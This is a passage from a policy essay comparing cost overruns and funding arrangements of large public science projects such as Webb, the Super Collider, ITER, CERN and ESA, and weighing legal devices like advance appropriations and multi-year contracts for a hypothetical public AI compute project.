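John Casani, who chaired the panel, told Spaceflight Now that the budget had been too small for the work. This was partly because the estimate was wrong, so a five-year appropriation based on it would also have run short. The panel calculated that the 2009 baseline was $340 million to $640 million too low, but the expected total rose by $1.5 billion in the next 18 months. That is roughly the increase to expect if late work costs two to three times as much, although the panel's new estimate also included larger reserves.

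Congress was not solely responsible for this. NASA's astrophysics division decided how much of its budget went to Webb each year, and Congress added money several times. But the division had a fixed total, so it could have given Webb what it needed only by taking money from other missions.

The panel thought that NASA could launch Webb in September 2015 if the project got about $250 million more in each of 2011 and 2012. Webb got about $477 million in 2011 instead of the $710 million the panel had called for. NASA's next plan put the launch in 2018 and the total cost at $8.84 billion, though the schedule included 13 months of funded slack. As the panel had warned, spending less in 2011 apparently raised later costs by more than it saved.

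### The attempt to cancel Webb

In July 2011, the House subcommittee that funds NASA proposed cancelling Webb, calling it "billions of dollars over budget and plagued by poor management". Mikulski had requested the review to save the telescope, but it gave opponents a good argument for cancelling it. The bill containing the proposal would have cut NASA's total budget by $1.6 billion, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *House Approps Subcommittee Recommends Deep Cut for NASA, Terminate JWST*.

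The extra money for Webb also had to come from other programs. AIP's *Recent Developments on James Webb Space Telescope* (2011) reported that in September the subcommittee's chairman, Frank Wolf, complained that the White House had not named any cuts to pay for the increase. NASA eventually moved $156 million from other science accounts in fiscal 2012. Scott told Congress that the agency also delayed several missions and ended an agreement with Europe on two Mars missions.

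In November 2011, Congress kept funding Webb but capped the cost of designing and building it at $8 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The James Webb Space Telescope* (2018), NASA had to notify Congress if it expected to exceed the cap. The agency could then keep spending for 18 months, after which it had to stop unless Congress passed a law allowing it to continue.

Webb overran a second time despite a steady budget. It kept to its new budget until 2017, when the work began to take longer than planned, partly because of errors such as using the wrong voltage in an electrical test. On 26 March 2018, NASA told Congress that Webb would probably exceed the limit. The next month, hardware on the sunshield's cover came loose during testing, and NASA allowed another five and a half months to deal with it. GAO found that the total rose to $9.7 billion mainly because the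 contractor's staff had to be kept on for longer.

Congress raised the limit in February 2019, well before the 18 months ended. NASA had already spent most of the $8 billion, and contractors had delivered all the flight hardware. Cancelling Webb then would have saved perhaps a tenth of its cost.

### The Super Collider and the space station

The Superconducting Super Collider was a particle accelerator that the Energy Department was building in a tunnel under Texas. Its sponsors first estimated that it would cost a little over $4 billion. In 1989, a senior official said that the department would build it for $5.9 billion "or we are not going to build it at all", according to AIP's *Looking Back* (1993). By 1993, the energy secretary expected it to cost just under $11 billion.

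Some of the increase came from costs that the department had left out of its estimates. Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was* lists about $1.1 billion of these, for detectors, early operations, land and project management. Roy Schwitters, the collider's director, told the television station KIII that widening the opening of the beam tube by one centimetre had added another $1 billion. The project also never had a fully working system for tracking its costs, so its managers struggled to explain to Congress where the money had gone.

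On 24 June 1993, the House voted 280–150 to end the Super Collider, according to AIP's *House Roll Call Vote on Cancellation of Superconducting Super Collider* (1993). The Senate wanted to continue the project, and negotiators from the two chambers restored $640 million for it in the spending bill. AIP's *Back to the Precipice* (1993) reports that the House rejected that bill on 19 October. Time gives the vote as 282–143. The project had spent about $2 billion, including money from Texas, and the collider was about 20% complete.

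The collider also lost support for reasons other than its cost. Many new members of Congress had promised to cut the deficit, and 81 of the 113 freshmen who voted in October opposed the project. Foreign governments had contributed little. Some physicists in other fields wanted it cancelled because they thought it was taking their money, but the cancellation did not increase funding for other areas of physics, according to the American Physical Society's *October 1993*.

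The space station had many of the same problems. President Reagan had proposed it in 1984 at a cost of $8 billion, and by 1993 NASA had spent more than that without putting any of it in orbit. On 23 June 1993, the day before the first collider vote, the House voted 216 to 215 against canceling the station.

AIP points out that the station supported far more jobs and spread them across more of the country. A spokesman for the collider said the project was "big enough to be visible" but too small for the lost jobs to outweigh the savings. The difference in jobs is a plausible explanation for why the station did better, but it didn't make the station safe. One more vote against the station in the House would have defeated it there, though the Senate might still have saved it.

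### Mars Sample Return and Roman

By 2026, Mars Sample Return had no champion as powerful as Mikulski had been for Webb. The White House called the program unaffordable. Live Science's *NASA's Mars Sample Return is dead* reports that the explanation accompanying the January spending bill said the agreement "does not support the existing Mars Sample Return (MSR) program". Congress kept $110 million for related technology.

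Uncertain funding had already harmed the mission. In November 2023, NASA slowed the work because it didn't know how much money it would receive, and the laboratory in charge later laid off staff. NASA had since found options that might return the samples by 2035 for less than $11 billion. GAO reports that NASA began shutting the programme down before it had finished studying those options.

The Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope has a much better record. NASA's preliminary estimate, made a few years before the project had a baseline, was $3.2 billion to $3.8 billion, according to GAO. The first baseline, set in 2020, was about $3.9 billion, and the pandemic raised it to $4.3 billion in 2021. Roman launched on 30 August 2026, nine months ahead of the revised schedule. SpacePolicyOnline's *Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope Lifts Off to Open New Insights* (2026) notes that NASA had been advertising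 the telescope as under budget but now describes it as "on budget".

isstracker.pl's *NASA sets early September launch date for Roman Space Telescope* reports that one person on the project credited a cost cap combined with "forward-phased" funding, in which more of the money comes early. The opposite happened to Webb and Dragonfly. The US spy satellite agency had also given NASA Roman's main mirror, an advantage few projects can copy.

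Even so, Roman survived four rounds of proposed budget cuts, according to Astronomy's *Roman Space Telescope lifts off* (2026), and the White House wanted to cancel it as recently as 2025. In the 2018 round, it was at risk partly because Webb needed more money. A project that controls its own costs can therefore still be threatened by another project's overrun.

### How common are overruns?

Webb and the collider are famous because they went wrong, so they are a poor guide to the average project. GAO's *NASA* (2025) covers 53 large NASA projects that had finished development or were in its last stage. Thirty of them kept development costs within 15% of their baseline. Three projects in the Artemis Moon programme accounted for almost half of all the overruns.

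These statistics count only cost growth after NASA has set a baseline. Dragonfly got its baseline in 2024, after its costs had risen by more than half, so GAO's 2026 review shows no overrun for it. The combined overrun for current projects can also fall without any savings. It dropped from $7.6 billion to $4.4 billion in 2024 mainly because two projects left the list (GAO, *NASA Assessments of Major Projects*, 2024).

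The best-known figures on other kinds of projects come from Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning researcher at Oxford. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), which he wrote with Dan Gardner, draws on a database of more than 16,000 projects. Just under half met their budget, but only 8.5% met both budget and schedule. The average cost overrun was 120% for nuclear power stations, 73% for IT projects, 60% for aerospace and only 1% for solar farms.

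In *Debunking Fake News in a Post-Truth Era* (2018), Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui argued that the sample in Flyvbjerg's earlier work on transport was not representative, and that he exaggerated overruns by measuring from an early estimate, before planners had settled what they would build. Flyvbjerg's sample did depend on which projects had usable records. He thought this made projects look better than they were, since managers of badly run projects have a reason to hide their figures, but nobody can be sure which way the bias goes.

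Flyvbjerg has the better argument about which estimate to use here, because legislators approve a project on the basis of an early figure and will remember that figure when the price rises. But his averages are not reliable enough to predict the overrun of one public AI project.

### What separated the survivors

| Project and date | Cost at that point | Progress | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Collider, 1993 | Up from about $4 billion to almost $11 billion | About 20% complete | Congress cancelled it |
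| Space station, 1993 | Over $8 billion spent | Nothing in orbit | The House kept it by one vote |
| Webb, 2011 | 78% above baseline | About $3.5 billion spent | Congress kept it, with a limit |
| Webb, 2019 | 95% above the first baseline | All flight hardware delivered | Congress raised the limit |
| Orion crew capsule, 2026 | About 50% above baseline for development | Carried astronauts around the Moon | NASA kept it |
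| Mars Sample Return, 2026 | About $11 billion, with no formal baseline | Early design | Congress ended it |
| SLS Block 1B rocket, 2026 | 6% above baseline for development | Tests and first parts | NASA cancelled it |

Projects with finished hardware tended to survive, though the space station is an exception. The size of the overrun doesn't explain these decisions. Block 1B had by far the smallest overrun, and NASA cancelled it mostly because its plans for the Moon had changed.

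Whether sponsors could offer a new cost estimate also seems to have mattered in the four cases where Congress faced a serious proposal to cancel a project. NASA had a new plan for Webb by November 2011, and President Clinton chose a cheaper design for the space station less than a week before the House vote. But the Energy Department could not promise a firm estimate for the collider until June 1994, and Mars Sample Return had no current estimate when Congress ended it. It makes sense that a legislator would rather vote for a high cost than an unknown one, but four cases can't establish a rule.

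Premise 5 is right that rising costs create political risk. They give opponents an argument, force supporters to find money elsewhere and can require a new vote. For example, if a NASA project's development costs rise more than 30% above baseline, the law requires Congress to authorise it again. But Congress has several times kept funding projects despite large overruns, so an overrun does not necessarily lead to cancellation. A public AI project would probably be most at risk of cancellation in its first few years, before it had trained a model that people wanted to keep using.

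### Would a company do any better?

Investors can react to rising costs as harshly as legislators, and much faster. In October 2022, Meta forecast capital spending of $34 billion to $39 billion for the following year, and its shares lost about a quarter of their value in a day. It spent about $28 billion in 2023, less than the year before. By 2025 Meta was spending about $70 billion a year, whereas nobody ever restarted the Super Collider. A company can reverse a cut as soon as its managers and investors change their minds, without another vote in Congress.

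Computing hardware should also be easier to keep on budget than a telescope. An agency can buy thousands of identical chips at a price it knows in advance, and it can train models on a cluster that is only one-fifth built, whereas a collider at that stage can't run experiments. Flyvbjerg similarly attributes the small cost overruns on solar farms to builders installing the same panel again and again.

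Chips and related equipment make up about 80% of a data centre's cost. If they arrive at the agreed price and everything else costs 62% more than planned, which is Flyvbjerg's average for buildings, the total rises by only 12%. Putting off part of a telescope makes it more expensive, but an agency that waits for its chips mainly loses time.

Chip prices can still jump when supplies are short, as Anthropic found when it had to buy short-term capacity. And a project that needed its own power station might have overruns more like those of nuclear plants. But overall, a public computing project would probably run less risk of a Webb-style overrun than NASA's record suggests.

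The harder problem is that a frontier AI project has no fixed end point. Suppose its sponsors promise to match the leading companies for five years at $10 billion a year, or $50 billion in total. If private spending starts at $10 billion and grows by a factor of 1.6 a year, keeping that promise would cost $158 billion over the same period. The project would be more than 200% over budget even if every chip arrived on time and at the agreed price. The sponsors could avoid the overrun by asking for $158 billion at the start, but they would have to persuade Congress to approve all that growth in advance.

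## Projects funded by several governments at once: ITER, CERN and the European Space Agency

A government that can't promise a project ever larger sums may look for partners to share the cost. Each partner contributes money, but its finance ministry or legislature can later decide to withdraw support.

Suppose seven governments fund a project equally, and each has a one-in-ten chance of sharply cutting its contribution in any year. If their decisions are independent, at least one will do so in about half of all years (1 − 0.9⁷ = 52%). If they all pay cash into one account, a cut by one government loses the project up to a seventh of its income, which it can usually survive. But if each government builds one part of a machine that needs all seven, a cut by any of them can delay the whole project, and this risk arises about five times as often as it would with one sponsor. Pooling cash is less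 safe than these figures suggest, because a recession strains many governments' budgets at once.

Three large science organisations have shared costs in different ways.

| | ITER | CERN | European Space Agency, optional programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a member owes | A fixed fraction of the machine | A share of the budget, based on national income | The amount it chose to subscribe |
| Form | Mostly components, some cash | Cash | Cash, most of which returns as contracts |
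| For how long | 35 years, with no exit in the first ten | As long as it stays a member | Until the programme ends |
| If costs rise | Each member pays for its own parts, and a larger total budget needs unanimity | The laboratory cuts, delays or borrows, unless members vote more | Members cover the first 20%, and beyond that they may leave |

### ITER: paying in components

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. The European Union pays five-elevenths of the construction cost through Euratom, its nuclear body. China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States pay one-eleventh each. These members contribute about 90% of the machine in kind, as components or work (Abreu and Pitts, *Status of ITER*, 2026).

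Japan, for example, orders magnet coils for ITER from Japanese manufacturers, pays them in yen and ships the coils to France. ITER credits Japan with a value that the members agreed in advance, measured in ITER's own accounting unit. If a coil costs twice as much as Japan expected, Japan pays the difference and gets no extra credit. This suits the US Congress, which required in 2005 that the United States not be liable for overruns on parts made elsewhere.

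ITER's members signed their agreement in November 2006, and the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006) includes the text. The agreement looks much firmer than an annual appropriation. No member could give notice to leave for the first ten years, and the EU, as host, can never leave. A member that does leave still owes its share of the construction cost. But the agreement sets no penalty for a missed payment, and a dispute goes to arbitration only if both sides agree.

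### Why nobody knows what ITER costs

ITER's total cost can't be calculated because its members don't pool their costs. IFPiLM's *ITER's new project baseline*, from a Polish fusion institute, also attributes the difficulty of estimating the total to in-kind contributions. Even the initial cost figure is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025) gives it as $10 billion after inflation in one passage and about $18 billion in 2023 dollars in another.

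The US Energy Department expects to spend $6.5 billion on its one-eleventh share of ITER. At that rate, the whole project would cost about $72 billion. That is probably too high, because manufacturing is cheaper in China and India than in the United States and the American figure includes $1.4 billion for contingencies. In 2018, the department estimated the total at $65 billion, while the ITER Organization, which runs the project, estimated it at about $22 billion.

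The estimates below are therefore only a rough guide to how much the price has risen. The dates are more reliable.

| Plan | First operation | Operation with full fusion fuel | Cost, as stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | Not comparable | $10 billion or $18 billion, in recent dollars |
| 2010 | 2019 | 2027 | Europe's share up from €2.7 billion to €7.2 billion |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 | $5.2 billion more |
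| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 | About €5 billion more |

ITER's latest delay is shorter than it appears from the first column of dates. Under the 2016 plan, ITER would have run a brief, low-energy test in 2025 and then gone back to assembly, according to slides by Becoulet. The 2024 plan skips that test and starts with a more complete machine. The date for reaching full magnetic energy slipped by three years, from 2033 to 2036, and the date for using full fusion fuel slipped by four.

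In November 2024, the members endorsed the new plan's overall approach but asked for lower costs and risks, according to the ITER Organization's *35th ITER Council* (2024). The project now follows that plan and is doing well so far. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that in July 2026 workers installed the sixth of the reactor core's nine sections almost six months ahead of schedule.

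### How Congress treated its promise

For fiscal 2008, the White House asked Congress for $160 million for ITER, and both the House and Senate bills provided enough for it. In December 2007, two months after the ITER agreement came into force, negotiators merging the bills cut the contribution to zero. They left $10.7 million for related research and barred the Energy Department from using money from its other fusion work to make up the loss, according to AIP's *ITER* (2008).

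The negotiators were trying to bring total spending below a limit set by President Bush, so the budget fight interrupted ITER for reasons unrelated to the project. The US Department of Energy's *Impacts of H.R. 2764, the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2008* said that the United States "defaults on its commitments" and expected up to 40 layoffs. In January, the department told ITER it would defer its cash payment and delay ordering parts that took a long time to make, according to the fusion newsletter FPN.

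Congress later restored some of the money, but the year's total was about a sixth of the request. The next fiscal year began under stopgap funding. FPN's *U.S. Set to Receive ITER Funding* (2009) reports that negotiators agreed on $124 million in February 2009, after the American team had struggled for two years to keep even a minimal staff.

Senators then tried repeatedly to end the funding:

- In 2013, a subcommittee removed the money because the Energy Department had not said how much ITER would cost in total or how long it would take (Physics Today's *Senate budget proposal removes all funding for ITER* (2013)).
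- In 2014, the subcommittee ordered a withdrawal and left $75 million to finish existing contracts. Senator Lamar Alexander said leaving would save at least $3.9 billion, according to Kramer (2014), in *Senate panel orders US withdrawal from ITER*.
- In 2015, the subcommittee left ITER out of its bill, after the House had voted $150 million (Physics Today's *Senate subcommittee to US government* (2015)).
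- In 2016, the full committee dropped ITER for the third year running. Senator Dianne Feinstein said the cut was necessary to support laboratories and universities at home, as Ambrose (2016), in *Senate Moving Fast on DOE Spending Bill that Defunds ITER*, reports.
- In 2017, the committee again recommended nothing (FPN's *Senate Appropriations Committee Recommends Massive FY2018 Fusion Energy Budget Cut* (2017)).

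The House wanted to keep paying, and the United States stayed in ITER. All five attempts came before October 2017, when the agreement first allowed a member to give notice of withdrawal. Even after that date, the United States would have owed its share of construction, so Alexander's saving depended on breaking the agreement, which doesn't seem to have concerned the committee much.

American funding for ITER has been far less steady than ordinary budgets. In the Congressional Research Service's figures for 2007 to 2024, which are mostly in 2023 dollars, funding changed by more than half in six of the 17 year-to-year comparisons and by less than a tenth in another six. Changes of more than half were rare among the domestic agencies that Wildavsky studied. The treaty may well have kept the United States from leaving, but it did not make American payments predictable.

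### Cash goes first

Congress has been more willing to fund American-made components for ITER than to give cash to its central organisation. By the end of 2023, American companies had received more than $900 million of the US funding for ITER, and national laboratories had received over $500 million. The compromise for fiscal 2015 reserved at least $125 million for American-made hardware, according to Physics Today's *US will stay in ITER*. FPN's *US Congress Passes FY2015 Funding Bill* (2014) gives the total as $150 million, which left at most $25 million in cash for the central organisation.

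The US Department of Energy's *Fusion Energy Sciences FY 2027 Congressional Justification* shows $56 million in cash for ITER in fiscal 2025 and none in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, the department requested no cash and $77.5 million for hardware, which would cut the total by 55%. In its budget document, the US government called ITER "overbudget" and proposed spending the savings on fusion in the United States.

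Members contribute components such as magnets, but ITER also needs cash to pay its staff and assemble the parts. Members' total contributions were similar in 2023 and 2024, at €623 million and €602 million, but the cash portion fell from €541 million (ITER Organization, *2023 Financial Report*) to €386 million (ITER Organization, *2024 Financial Report*, 2025).

In July 2026, ITER's director-general told staff to expect a shortfall of about €170 million a year, roughly 20% of income, because several members planned to pay less cash between 2026 and 2028. ITER would cut 6–8% of its posts and defer about €200 million of other payments. These figures come from a letter by staff unions that are fighting the job cuts, Renouveau & Démocratie's *Staff reductions decided at the ITER Organization (IO) in July 2026* (2026). The ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026), the official account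 of the June meeting, praises the project's progress and doesn't mention a shortfall.

Still, the letter quotes the director-general's message in detail, and the message is consistent with the American budget. The United States paid about €61 million in cash in 2024, according to the ITER Organization (2025), so stopping those payments would account for a little over a third of the gap. ITER is therefore laying off engineers while it is ahead of schedule. It hopes to resume the deferred work before 2029, but some of the people who know how to do that work will have left by then.

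### Europe's gap

By 2010, the cost of the European Union's share of ITER had risen so much that it needed about €1.4 billion more for 2012 and 2013 than its seven-year budget allowed. National governments capped Europe's spending on construction and told the European Commission to find the money in existing budgets. Governments and the European Parliament did not agree on a solution until December 2011, when they provided €1.3 billion, much of it from unused room in other parts of the budget, including farming.

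New seven-year EU budgets allowed larger increases. ITER got about €2.99 billion for 2014–2020, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2017), and €5.61 billion for 2021–2027, according to Research Professional News' *Iter fusion programme gets €5.6 billion while Euratom receives €1.4bn*. So the EU can nearly double a project's budget, and the money is then fairly secure. But it has a good opportunity to do this only once every seven years, and private spending that grows 1.6-fold a year would grow 27-fold in that time.

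### Was money the main cause of the delays?

Funding limits probably don't fully explain ITER's earlier delays and cost growth. The US Energy Department also lists design changes, regulation and poor leadership at the ITER Organization as causes. An outside assessment in 2013 was highly critical of the management, and the members replaced the director-general in 2015.

The department attributes the 2024 plan mostly to the pandemic and to problems making parts that nobody had made before. Sections of the vacuum vessel arrived late with edges that didn't line up, and cooling pipes on the heat shield cracked. The members also switched the reactor's inner wall from beryllium to tungsten, which the Congressional Research Service says will cost about $1 billion. The United States, despite its erratic budgets, had delivered five of its seven central magnet modules by the end of fiscal 2025.

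However, the way members pay for ITER made some of these engineering problems worse. Each government wanted its own industry to learn how to build fusion reactors, so South Korea makes four sections of the vacuum vessel and Europe makes five, and all nine have to fit together. A single buyer with cash could have ordered them from one factory.

### CERN: a subscription in cash

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, comes closer to pooling cash. Its 25 member states together pay about 1.3 billion Swiss francs a year. Each member's share depends on its national income and is capped at a quarter of the total. Germany pays the most, about a fifth. A member that falls about two years behind can lose its vote. Legislatures still have to approve the money, but they usually treat it as a payment they already owe. This steady funding is one reason advocates of a public European AI centre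 often cite CERN as a model.

A member that wants to pay less has to persuade the other members to lower the total, or leave. Germany persuaded CERN's other members to do so in 1996, when reunification was straining its budget. The CERN Council had approved the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) two years earlier. In December 1996 it reduced all the members' contributions, starting with a cut of about 7.5% in 1997 and reaching 9.3% by 2001. Chris Llewellyn Smith, CERN's director-general at the time, writes in *Genesis of the Large Hadron Collider* (2015) that in return the Council let CERN borrow to build the collider in one stage instead of two, though the plan had no contingency left.

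In 2001, a review found that CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) would cost about 480 million Swiss francs more than planned, an 18% increase, with magnets accounting for a large part of it. CERN also needed more money for the experiments and computing. Its members refused to raise their contributions, so CERN cut other research, delayed the LHC and borrowed €300 million from the European Investment Bank in December 2002. The LHC first circulated beams in 2008, three years later than planned in 1996.

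CERN could borrow because the bank expected 20 or so governments to keep paying their subscriptions for years. The Super Collider in Texas had no such income to borrow against. CERN's project was also much easier to afford because it reused an existing 27-kilometre tunnel and several non-members helped to pay, including the United States, which contributed $531 million.

CERN wants to build a successor to the LHC in a new 91-kilometre tunnel. Its 2025 feasibility study put the cost of the first stage at about 15 billion francs. Spread over 12 years, that is 1.25 billion a year, nearly as much as the members' total contribution today. CERN hopes to pay for much of it from its existing budget as spending on the LHC declines. In 2024 a German official said his government could not afford the plan. Private donors pledged about €860 million in December 2025, an unusually large sum for a physics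 laboratory but under 6% of the cost. The members are due to decide in about 2028.

Protecting a subscription from cuts can also leave a country's other research more exposed to them. Britain pays for its CERN membership and much of its own physics through the same national funding body. *Future of UK physics threatened by 'ruinous' funding cuts* (Banks, 2026) reports that in July 2026, cuts at that body led to the cancellation of several large international projects. Britain owes its CERN subscription as long as it remains a member, so other work had to absorb the cuts.

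### The European Space Agency: members choose what to fund

The European Space Agency (ESA) has mandatory and optional programmes. All 23 member states must pay for the mandatory ones, which cover science and basic running costs, in proportion to national income. They set the amount for five years at a time and must agree unanimously, so one government can hold the science budget down. Ministers froze that budget in 1995, and inflation reduced its value for years afterwards.

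Most of ESA's money goes to optional programmes, such as rockets, weather satellites and human spaceflight. Each government decides whether to subscribe money to a programme. Those that do must cover their share of any overrun up to 20% of the original cost, excluding inflation. If costs rise further, any participant may withdraw, and those that want to continue must agree on how to pay for the rest.

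This rule limits each government's risk, which probably makes governments more willing to join. But when some members leave, others can follow. Suppose five states each put €2 billion into a €10 billion programme, and its cost doubles. Each state pays €4 billion if all five stay, but if two leave, the other three must pay almost €6.7 billion each, and one of them may then leave as well.

ESA also has to award contracts to companies in the countries that fund it. It compares each country's share of the contracts with its share of the contributions. A country that pays 10% and receives 10% has a ratio of 1, and ESA has to keep every country's ratio above an agreed minimum. A finance minister can then tell parliament that the money will return as contracts for the country's own companies. But ESA can't always choose the cheapest or fastest supplier. Companies in 13 countries build the Ariane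 6 rocket, for instance. *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, recommends phasing out the rule.

Outside partners add further risk. ESA planned its ExoMars rover with NASA, which pulled out in 2012 when cost overruns on the Webb telescope were straining its budget. ESA then turned to Russia for the landing platform and the rocket, but ended that partnership in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine. The rover was already built by then, and is now due to launch in 2028, ten years late.

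ESA's ministers make their largest commitments about every three years. In November 2025 they pledged a record €22.1 billion, up from €16.9 billion in 2022, or growth of about 9% a year before adjusting for inflation. That is fast for this field but far slower than the growth of private spending on AI.

### Doubling the budget within a year

Suppose a shared AI project with a budget of €10 billion a year discovers that it needs €20 billion next year.

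Under ITER's rules, every member of a shared compute project would have to approve an increase in its total budget. Each would then have to get the money through its own legislature. An American official who started in December would normally wait 22 months for the money, and the EU might have to wait for its next seven-year budget. Members could contribute computing in kind more easily than reactor parts, since each could supply a complete cluster that worked without the others. If one member failed to deliver, the project would lose only that member's share. However, a large training run works best on chips that are close together.

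CERN's convention lets a two-thirds majority adopt a budget, so a single government couldn't veto the increase. But every member would owe twice as much, including those that had voted against it, and some would probably threaten to leave. Borrowing would be quicker. If the project borrowed €10 billion at 3% and repaid it over 20 years, it would owe about €670 million a year, or 6.7% of its normal budget. It could afford one such loan, but if it borrowed €10 billion every year for five years, repayments would rise to about a third of its normal budget, and it would still be spending only €20 billion a year. CERN's own loan was worth less than half a year's contributions.

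The project might also ask companies to contribute, but Europe's experience is discouraging. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, which buys supercomputers for the EU and its partner states, was meant to get €900 million from private partners for 2021–2027. EU auditors found that it had received 0.3% of that, according to Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER*.

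ESA's design has the best chance of doubling the budget in time, because governments can pay more without the others matching them. Poland added almost €300 million to its subscriptions in 2023, between the regular ministerial meetings. But if the project's cost doubled, every participant would be free to leave. The contract rule would also be hard to satisfy, since most of the money would go to American and Asian chip companies. Two or three rich governments might go ahead anyway. The project would then depend on their national budgets, and those governments would have to find another large increase the following year.

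## Legal ways to make public funding larger or steadier

A government could promise several years of funding at the start to avoid asking for an increase every year. Premise 6 is that if the project sells nothing, no legal device for doing this solves all three problems described so far: slow growth, interruptions and the political risk of rising costs.

### Why a legislature rarely binds its successors

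Any Congress can repeal a law that an earlier one passed, and the British Parliament follows the same rule. A promise of money for 2032 will therefore be kept only if every Congress until then leaves it in place. Contracts are somewhat stronger because, if Congress stops funding one, the courts can make the government pay damages, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1996 in a case about savings banks.

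A constitutional amendment is stronger still. In June 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany amended its constitution so that the government could borrow €100 billion, about twice the annual defence budget, for the armed forces outside the usual debt limit. But the amendment needed a two-thirds majority in both chambers, which would be hard to get for a research project.

Legislators also have good reasons to keep voting every year. If an agency misuses its money, Congress can cut the next appropriation or attach conditions to it. *Congress Domain Appropriations Time and Chevron* (2024) describes this as Congress's main way of enforcing its wishes and says that permanent appropriations weaken it. A yearly appropriation ends unless the House, the Senate and the President all agree to renew it, so either chamber can force a change by refusing. Stopping a permanent appropriation requires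 all three to agree, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto.

The US Constitution limits appropriations for armies to two years because the framers feared a standing army that Congress couldn't defund. Some legislators might have the same fear about a government laboratory building the world's most capable AI.

Long-term commitments also make other programmes less secure. When budgets shrink, cuts fall more heavily on programmes without long-term contracts, as O'Rourke (2016), a naval analyst at the Congressional Research Service, told a House committee.

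### Voting the whole price at the start

The simplest way is to appropriate the full cost in the first year and let the agency keep the money until it is spent. Full funding is already the normal rule for American weapons, and the sums can be large. Congress paid for two aircraft carriers at once in fiscal 1983 and again in fiscal 1988, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Multiyear Procurement (MYP) and Block Buy Contracting in Defense Acquisition* (2025).

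Until the money runs out, this avoids most of the delays that stopgaps and shutdowns cause. But the agency can't spend more than the original sum without another vote, and a later Congress can easily cancel whatever is unspent.

In August 2022, Congress gave the Internal Revenue Service about $79 billion on top of its normal budget, to spend by September 2031. No Republican voted for the law. Republicans won the House three months later and secured the first cuts in a 2023 debt-limit deal. By March 2025, Congress had cancelled about $42 billion of the money.

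A computing project could protect its money by signing contracts quickly, since Congress usually cancels only funds an agency hasn't yet committed. But the project would then have to choose its chips for 2030 several years early.

### Advance appropriations

An advance appropriation is money that Congress votes in one year's bill for an agency to use in a later year, usually the next one. Congress first used one in 1962, for airport grants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Advance Appropriations, Forward Funding, and Advance Funding*. The money counts against the spending limits of the year when it becomes available, and Congress usually restricts how much it provides this way.

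A 2009 law authorised advance appropriations for most of the veterans' health care budget, and later laws added disability payments and other benefits. This advance funding kept veterans' hospitals and clinics running normally during the 42-day funding lapse in the autumn of 2025, although nearly 37,000 of the department's employees were on furlough or working without pay (Fox News, *Nearly 37,000 VA employees furloughed or working without pay amid government shutdown*). The department's medical researchers had multi-year money instead, and AAMC, which represents American medical schools, noted that they could continue until it ran out.

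The drawback is that the department has to forecast its needs much earlier. It prepared its estimates for fiscal 2027 between May and July 2024, using data from 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Veterans Affairs FY2026 Appropriations* (2026). Each year it updates the forecast and can ask Congress for a top-up, known as a "second bite".

The forecasts can be too low or too high. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Veterans Affairs FY2025 Appropriations* records that in July 2024 the department told Congress it would be $12 billion short for medical care in fiscal 2025. That was about a tenth of its health budget. The department also asked for $2.9 billion for benefits. Congress provided the money, but the department turned out not to need it.

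Errors would be much larger for frontier compute. Suppose a planner expects private spending to grow by a factor of 1.6 a year, but it doubles every year. After three years, her project has only about half the money it needs to keep pace. She can ask for more, but the request is for an ordinary appropriation, with the usual delays.

Congress can also cancel funding it has approved in advance. In 1975 it began funding the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years ahead, to keep decisions about programmes away from budget politics. President Ford had proposed five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Public Broadcasting* (2025). In March 2025, Congress voted the corporation $535 million for fiscal 2027. In July it cancelled that money and the advance for 2026. About a week later the corporation announced that it would close, according to the same report.

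Cancelling the broadcasters' money was easier than restoring it would be, because the Senate can approve a president's request to cancel funds by a simple majority, while an ordinary appropriations bill usually needs 60 of its 100 votes. Veterans' hospitals have the same legal protection the broadcasters had, but they are safer because both parties want to fund them, whereas many Republicans had long accused public broadcasters of bias.

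### Multi-year contracts with a cancellation payment

Under multi-year procurement, the Pentagon signs one contract for two to five years of purchases. Congress must approve each contract above $500 million in two separate laws, and it still appropriates the money one year at a time. If Congress stops funding a contract, the Pentagon must renegotiate, suspend or end it, and may owe the supplier for investments made in expectation of later orders.

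Suppose a contract pays $2 billion a year for five years, and a new Congress wants to end it after two. Without a cancellation payment, canceling would save $6 billion. If the supplier can claim $2 billion for a factory it built, the saving falls to $4 billion, and the government gets nothing for the cancellation payment.

A cancellation payment would protect a chip order less well than a missile order. A missile factory has few other customers, but a chip supplier could sell the same chips to Anthropic or Google. While demand was strong, the supplier would lose little from a cancellation, so the payment would be small and would do less to discourage Congress from cancelling.

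Frontier compute would also have trouble meeting the legal conditions. The Pentagon has to show that the design is stable and that it expects to need about the same quantity throughout the contract. An AI project would need more chips every year, and newer ones. In 1997 Congress created a looser arrangement called block buy contracting so that the Navy could order four submarines before it had built the first. Block buys have no fixed criteria and can last longer than five years, but Congress has rarely allowed them, and the contracts are less likely to include cancellation payments.

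Multi-year contracts produce modest savings. Most estimates range from 5% to 10%, and the Pentagon's cost analysts found savings of 2% to 8% on four aircraft programmes.

For fiscal 2026, the Pentagon asked for up to $28.8 billion in multi-year munitions contracts, and Congress allowed them for eight munitions but added only about $1.9 billion to speed up production, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. Appropriators complained that the Pentagon "has not demonstrated with necessary documentation" that the munitions qualified, according to Breaking Defense's *FY26 defense bill boosts budget by $8B* (2026).

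In July 2026, the Army raised the ceiling on its contract for Patriot interceptor missiles from about $4.8 billion to $58.6 billion and extended it to seven years. It committed no money at the time (Ames, 2026, *U.S. Army Awards replacing a 1-Year Undefinitized Contract Action*), and later Congresses may or may not fund the contract up to that ceiling.

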